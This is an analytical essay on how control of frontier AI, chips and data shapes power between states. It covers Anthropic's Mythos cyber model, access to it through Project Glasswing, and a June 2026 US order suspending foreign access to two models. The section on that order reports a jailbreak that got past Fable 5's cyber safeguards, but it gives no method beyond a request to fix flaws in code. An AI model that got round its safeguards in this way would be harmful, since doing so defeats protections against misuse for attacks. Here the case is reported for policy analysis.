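# Frontier AI, large datasets and the balance of power between states

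## How control of AI and data could concentrate security influence

States now use artificial intelligence (AI) to gather intelligence, defend computer networks and fight wars. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can each write software, sift documents and carry out tasks with many steps. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and most of the specialised chips that run them are also in those two countries, above all in the United States. Both countries also hold large collections of the data that make the models useful for security.

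Foreign Policy's *AI’s Gatekeepers Aren’t Prepared for What’s Coming* (2023) argued that the future balance of AI power would depend on whether AI spread like nuclear weapons, which stayed with a handful of states, or like smartphones, which reached almost everybody. Three years later, neither pattern fits well. The chips are concentrated in a few hands, somewhat as nuclear weapons are, but trained models have spread more freely because some developers publish them for anyone to download.

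Many security writers now argue that control of frontier AI and large datasets gives a few states disproportionate influence, could upset the balance of power, and deepens inequalities between states. The argument has several steps, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

An AI developer needs compute (processing power), data, researchers and money. Compute is very expensive. The electrical power that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran on grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who has and uses AI chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

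Much of the cost of developing frontier AI is fixed. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which cost the same whether the finished model serves a thousand people or a billion. A developer with a huge customer base therefore has a lower fixed cost per customer. A newcomer that spends a tenth as much gets a weaker model, of a kind that competitors may already give away.

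Fixed costs explain why there are few developers, but the same few stay ahead only if earlier gains help produce later ones. Revenue and investment buy chips, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole. Chips and high salaries then attract researchers, including many from China, as Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. AI models also do a growing part of the research, so a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains in this way how a lead compounds, but Anthropic has an interest in that account because it sells frontier models and favours tighter limits on its Chinese competitors' chips.

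A lead in compute probably compounds less than the raw ratios suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that a leading US lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide neatly into parallel jobs. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. Once the top labs use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, the pace of chip production will also limit their growth.

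Public web pages give no state much of a lead in AI, because everyone can copy them. Models learn general skills from human writing, much of it public, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), cites projections that the supply could run out between 2026 and 2032. Security services want other data, such as personnel files, medical and credit records, drone footage and intercepted traffic. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, says that Chinese actors buy compiled records from data vendors, gather more through the vehicles and drones that Chinese firms sell, copy traffic that crosses Chinese telecommunications equipment, and steal data, including Equifax credit data on about half of all Americans. A model can search these files, which are too numerous for any team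 of analysts to read, for the few people worth approaching.

Unlike chips, data can also be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. Lohn expects the problem to grow as companies record their working knowledge in forms that AI agents can use. Stolen blueprints for a chipmaking machine are of limited use without the engineers who know how to keep it running, but companies are now putting some of that knowledge into files.

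Talent may be the input on which the American position looks least secure. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. But the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

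The United States currently far outspends China on AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in a single year.

### Which countries hold the inputs

According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has newer estimates, from October 2026, made by tracing chips through customs records to the country where they end up. The table shows both sets of figures alongside Stanford HAI's count of notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art or drew wide attention, and the investment totals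 that The Next Web (2026) reported.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | no figure | The Next Web |

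The two compute rows come from different methods, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent does not show that China lost ground. There is better evidence that the American share is still rising. A Taiwanese news report on the customs data, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, put the United States at 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also put China at about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, which means China has many chips, but slower ones. Any total for China is uncertain, because smuggled chips may make up a third of it on Epoch AI's median estimate. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one and Parrack at nine to one. Either is a large lead, but a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips it depends on.

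Other rich countries have little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI now calls their role in AI clusters marginal.

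AI models appear more evenly spread across countries than compute does, but the counts change as older models are added to the underlying database. Segal's figures for 2024 are 40 American models and 15 Chinese, an apparent doubling of China's output in a year. Using revised data, Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025. Model counts also give small and large models equal weight. When Poleg weighted models in the same database by training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the frontier total.

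A sevenfold or ninefold lead in compute has so far given American labs a lead of only months over Chinese ones. Wang estimates six to nine months, and Lohn about half a year. The dispute over whether control of compute matters as much as its owners hope is in large part about how a country with a tenth of the chips stays that close.

### Balance of power, security dilemma and deterrence

A balance of power is a distribution of military and economic strength in which no state can impose its will on all the others. States maintain it by arming themselves or by allying against any state that grows too strong. A new technology can upset the balance without a war if it strengthens one side faster than the others can compensate and all sides begin to bargain with that advantage in mind.

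The security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. For example, a government with an AI model that finds software flaws can use its findings to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's. Its neighbours cannot see which it intends, so they prepare for the worse case. The dilemma is more severe where attack is easier than defence. Lohn judged in April 2026 that it was not yet clear whether AI would favour attack or defence in cyberspace.

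Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, by threatening harm it will not accept or by making the attack likely to fail. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. Better software weakens this kind of deterrence only if it helps an attacker find or disable the weapons needed to retaliate.

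### The claim as five links

With these terms the argument about AI and security becomes a chain that evidence can test.

1. A few states hold the compute, data, researchers and money that frontier AI requires.
2. These inputs yield military, intelligence and cyber capability.
3. The holders can deny the inputs, or the finished models, to others.
4. Rivals react in ways that raise the risk of war.
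5. States without the inputs fall further behind.

A state could gain great influence from technology that is scarce, useful and can be withheld from others, even if no rival ever resorted to force. Poor countries could also fall behind simply because they lack chips, even if nobody withheld anything from them. The claim may therefore be right about influence and wrong about war, or the reverse.

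National shares of compute are nearly enough to show whether a few states hold this input to AI. The question is more open for data, because many governments have records that no foreigner holds, and a state at war produces combat data that a richer state at peace cannot buy.

It is harder to judge whether these inputs produce security capability. The clearest signs that they do come from cybersecurity. Lohn testified that the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, and cited the company XBow, whose system topped a leaderboard for finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of every human competitor. Yet Lohn also thought that AI's boost to Chinese intrusions was so far "more hypothetical than realized". Anthropic goes much further, expecting a government to field a new capability in targeting or coordinating drone swarms within weeks. Parrack argues that nine times the compute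 can run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against each AI attacker. This argument is strongest for computer networks. On a battlefield, an army also needs munitions, trained crews and officers who trust the AI's output. If a state led in AI but fought no better for it, that would be strong evidence against the link between AI inputs and security capability.

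Denying a state access to a technology works only if that state cannot find a substitute in time. Governments can stop chip shipments and companies can close accounts, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, once others have downloaded it. Fear of being cut off can also make denial less effective by leading states to develop alternatives beforehand. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders may dread depending on technology that a foreign government could cut off in a crisis, and notes that their policy has been to promote domestic suppliers even if this means near-term shortages.

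Rivals might respond to a lead with more spending, theft, sabotage or force. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. It is disputed whether a narrow or a wide gap is more dangerous. Anthropic fears that in a close race companies would rush out models without proper safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate, so it concludes that a wide American lead would be safer. But a wide lead gives the weaker side a motive for preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The two arguments support opposite policies, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to choose between them.

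Segal doubts that national control over AI is "more than a pipe dream" for middle powers (influential countries that do not build the leading models), let alone for poorer states. If AI speeds up its own development, these countries may never catch up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that the gigawatt-scale sites planned in Australia and France will at best match what the industry leaders built years earlier. Middle powers answer that using AI widely may matter as much as inventing it. They have a point, since a country can use a cheap foreign model to improve its defences even as it falls further behind the frontier. Judging whether this is happening requires looking at what the country's hospitals, networks and armed forces can do, because counting its chips will not show it.

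### Companies and their governments

States do not own most of this technology. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. By Segal's figures, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal thinks such firms could themselves cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

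Still, every one of these companies is subject to some state's law. A government can require export licences, block a foreign investor, or become the first customer. It can also compel companies to cooperate. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order firms to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. A privately owned model can therefore serve as a national asset, and *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that people have come to view advanced AI this way.

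Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish a firm's headquarters from the territory where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection gives a government control by itself. The United States is unusual in having both, with most of the chips on its territory and most of the owners under its law.

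Governments can forbid AI companies from doing something more easily than they can compel them to act. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. Segal concludes that it is still an open question whether the firms or the state govern AI in the United States. In Segal's view, the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, where a policy of military-civil fusion moves commercial technology to the armed forces, though firms and the state do not always want the same things. This difference matters more for some of the five links than for others, because a government can deny a model to foreigners just by forbidding access but needs engineers to keep working on the model to turn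 it into military strength.

### What rival theories expect

Some analysts expect the state that leads in AI to dominate. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and others more boldly predict a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. A second group expects other states to catch up quickly. They can cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed dramatically in 2025 while cheap, open Chinese models spread abroad. A third group expects nuclear weapons to preserve the balance whichever state leads in AI, because no software advantage would let a state dictate to a rival that can still destroy its cities.

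## Claude Mythos: which countries got a model that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first to get access were about 50 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, these partners may use the model only for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to support the work.

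In June Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A private company was now deciding which foreign utilities, hospitals and state agencies could use one of the strongest hacking models to search their own systems for flaws. The case bears on two steps in the argument, whether frontier AI gives its holder real capability in cyberspace and whether the holder can keep that capability from others for long enough to matter.

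### Why the same skill serves defence and espionage

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as read other people's files. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. When a defender finds a vulnerability and reports it, the program's developers write a patch, a correction that users then install. An intelligence service that finds the same vulnerability may keep it secret and use it to read a foreign ministry's mail until someone else discovers and repairs it. Finding the flaw takes the same work in either case. Exploits are also useful to defenders, because building one proves that the flaw is real.

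The first users of Mythos Preview were mainly American and included government agencies, companies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Glasswing's terms allow those agencies to use the model only for defence, but China and Russia cannot check that they comply, so the programme worsens the security dilemma.

The value of early access depends on how many serious flaws people repair, and how many users install the repairs, before anyone else can find the flaws. Suppose a power company gets the model in April and finds a flaw in its control software, and hackers get an equally good model in September. If the supplier writes a patch by June and the company installs it by August, the hackers are too late to use the flaw. If the company's report waits in a queue until October, the hackers can find the flaw before the company fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*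 (2026), a progress report from May, justifies the programme as a way to give the most important defenders an advantage before similar models spread.

Defensive gains are also easier to share than offensive ones. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the repair protects every government that installs it, while a secret flaw helps only the state that knows about it. Even governments that Anthropic would never admit to the programme benefit from the repair. But a country without access to the model gets this protection mainly for software that it shares with others. Nobody else is likely to check a program that only its own tax office uses.

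### What testers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In the first, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

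The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that one before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos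 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Real networks are harder targets than these simulations, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once given access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The difference matters for espionage between major powers, which presumably keep their most valuable secrets on networks that defenders monitor.

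By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot yet check the total because Anthropic is withholding most of the details until users have installed the patches.

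Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to determine how much of this was due to the model by assessing the skill of exploiting flaws separately from the skill of finding them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

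The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the partners had also just received up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them at that scale. A start-up called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

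A check of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited programs, also suggests a modest gain. Curl moves data between computers, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five findings, of which only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview probably improved on them in this area by raising fewer false alarms and ranking the flaws better, which saves human time.

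If that is right, the countries outside Glasswing lost less than the publicity suggested. They could already search their own software with publicly available models, and Anthropic itself says many of these can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. They lacked the best tool for turning a flaw into a working attack, but attackers need that more than defenders do.

### Why repairs fall behind discoveries

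Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse the code, and volunteers called maintainers look after a lot of it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and only 75 had been patched, though Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

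Five months later the backlog was much larger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had analyzed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and early November the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

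The figure of 217 is too low, however. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, about one in eight. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counts only ledger entries marked "fixed". The same mismatch appears in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which compared the two counts in September.

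| Measure | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | VulnCheck |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 202 | 217 | VulnCheck |
| Patched, by Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 | Garrity; Anthropic |

By the dashboard's figures, maintainers released 208 fixes in about eight weeks. At that pace they would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws that still have no patch. The actual workload is smaller, because many of the reports will turn out to be trivial, duplicated or wrong. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of one set of findings as high or critical severity, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. The curl project examined 34 later reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

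Companies repair their own code much faster, largely because they do not have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. KIberblick notes that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch their own products, the fixes do not appear in Anthropic's ledger. The public figures therefore understate what Glasswing has achieved. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also has a commercial reason to present those figures harshly.

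Even so, slow repair shrinks the head start. Once rivals obtain an equally good model, they can find any flaw that remains unfixed. Users who haven't installed a patch are also exposed, because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't reliably show how many users have updated. The backlog is also worth stealing. External firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 to maintainers through that channel. Some of the rest are duplicates, but others are working flaws that the software's developers don't know about.

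Attackers do not seem to have made much use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The count doesn't show whether most of the flaws were useless to attackers or the patches arrived in time.

The benefit also depends on human skill. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that results may depend less on autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their output. A poorer state with few security specialists would therefore gain less from the same access than a large bank that employs many.

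### Who was admitted and who waited

The United Kingdom had early access through AISI, but most other governments had to ask for it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the second group of partners on 2 June. The group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations and governments depend on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the total was now about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new partners.

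Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports access to Mythos in India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and eight European countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Nearly all are close partners of the United States, and all except India are rich. None is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

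India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, held meetings to seek access, and the first Indian organisations got it a few weeks later. There were fewer than ten of them, from both government and business, in a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations have said who they are. An Indian hospital or state power company outside the group had no way to know whether anyone was checking the software it relied on.

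The European Union waited longer, although its institutions had more legal power over Anthropic. In the spring the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to one of its new models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said that once the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

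Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model in person. Within days Anthropic had agreed to give access to ENISA, the first EU agency to get it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying that the priority was a framework for secure access on the European side. According to heise online, one issue was how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

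A government that wants to search its networks for flaws with a foreign company's model may have to show that company its code and its weaknesses. If it refuses, it keeps those secret but can't use the model to search its networks.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. During that time, a US government order suspended all access to Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA still did not get the newest version, 5.1. Access came soon after the AI Office's powers took effect, which suggests that legal pressure may have helped. However, The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

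The wait harmed the EU less than it might have, because ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and the more recent GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). A company that withholds a model has little leverage over a government if a competitor will supply something similar.

The European Commission has since tried to make access less dependent on private negotiation. It plans to write a blueprint with ENISA for how European organisations can obtain advanced AI for cybersecurity, and to have its own capacity to evaluate models from 2027 (European Commission, 2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing in October with a separate scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access. Foreign defenders now have a more regular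 route to the models, but Anthropic, an American company, still decides who qualifies.

### How long the advantage lasted

Estimates of Anthropic's lead run from about five weeks to about seven months. The shorter estimate comes from Axios, which reported on 14 May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits.

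Epoch AI disagreed in part. Some of the tests that showed GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview had used an early version of Anthropic's model, weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received. Others were too easy to show a difference between the models. On harder exploitation tests, the April version was well ahead. The gap between the two on Epoch AI's index was four to five months of progress at the usual rate. If leading models kept to the earlier trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027.

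The five-week figure is probably more accurate for finding flaws, since older models were already strong at it, but a lead of several months is more plausible for building exploits. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some of these companies might release their models without safeguards against misuse.

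Anthropic lost its exclusive position when OpenAI matched its model, but American companies still controlled the capability. The balance between states depends on when a government hostile to the United States can use an equally capable model without an American company's permission. Until then, American agencies and the partners that Anthropic and OpenAI admit can search for flaws with tools that other states lack. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported will still be unpatched when a hostile government gets such a model, unless maintainers work much faster than they did this autumn.

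## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two US models

Anthropic could choose who used its strongest models only while the US government allowed it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

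No government had tried this before, so the episode is the best available test of whether a state can deny a finished AI model to other countries. It also gives some evidence of what a state gains and loses by doing so.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The US government and the UK's AISI had both helped test those safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

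A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly barred interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

The events that led to the order began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions one that a well-known figure posted on X on 10 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had also found one and reported it to the company. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy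 told Bessent about the jailbreak but said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to NewsTimes (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users.

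Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, probably because the order named only the newer models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of these early testers, the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, both American. But ENISA lost the access that Anthropic had agreed to about two weeks earlier.

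### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the order in public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it.

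The government has a good case. Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous for general release, and the public version was acceptable only if its safeguards held. The warning that the safeguards had failed came from an investor in Anthropic, which had a financial interest in the company's success. A long technical review would have given attackers time to use the jailbreak. A ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to evade, because an intelligence officer can open an account in another country under another name.

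Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over one would stop nearly all new releases.

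More than 80 security specialists, including staff of Nvidia and Adobe, agreed with the company and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. R Street quoted a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask. She called the order an "own goal" for national defence.

Outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, because the government did not publish its evidence. Some suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year and officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Within two weeks, however, the administration also restricted OpenAI's next model, which makes hostility to Anthropic a weaker explanation. The decision was hasty. S&P Global (2026) reported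 that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the government's export control office, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

### How the order differed from a control on goods

Export controls on goods apply at shipment. A chipmaker needs a licence to send a chip abroad, but once the chip arrives, the buyer can usually keep using it. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and users abroad only exchange text with it, so cutting them off takes effect at once, even for customers who have built the model into their daily work. But answering questions over the internet is much less clearly an export than shipping a chip is.

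The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It had never used one to restrict sales to every foreigner.

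Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is a poor fit for an order that also covered Belgian hospitals and Japanese banks.

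The law also has a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Whether the rule applies to an AI model depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the government controls | Whom this affects | How well export law fits |
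|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model | Anthropic's foreign employees | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, if the output is information needed to build or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Doubtfully, because the rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

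The order seems to have been of the broadest kind. Harvard Law Review doubts that the law allows an order that broad, because users never see the model's weights or code, and the department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government's best counterargument is that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so it cannot easily deny that access gives something away. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

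The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied with the order within hours despite doubts about its legal basis.

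### How access came back

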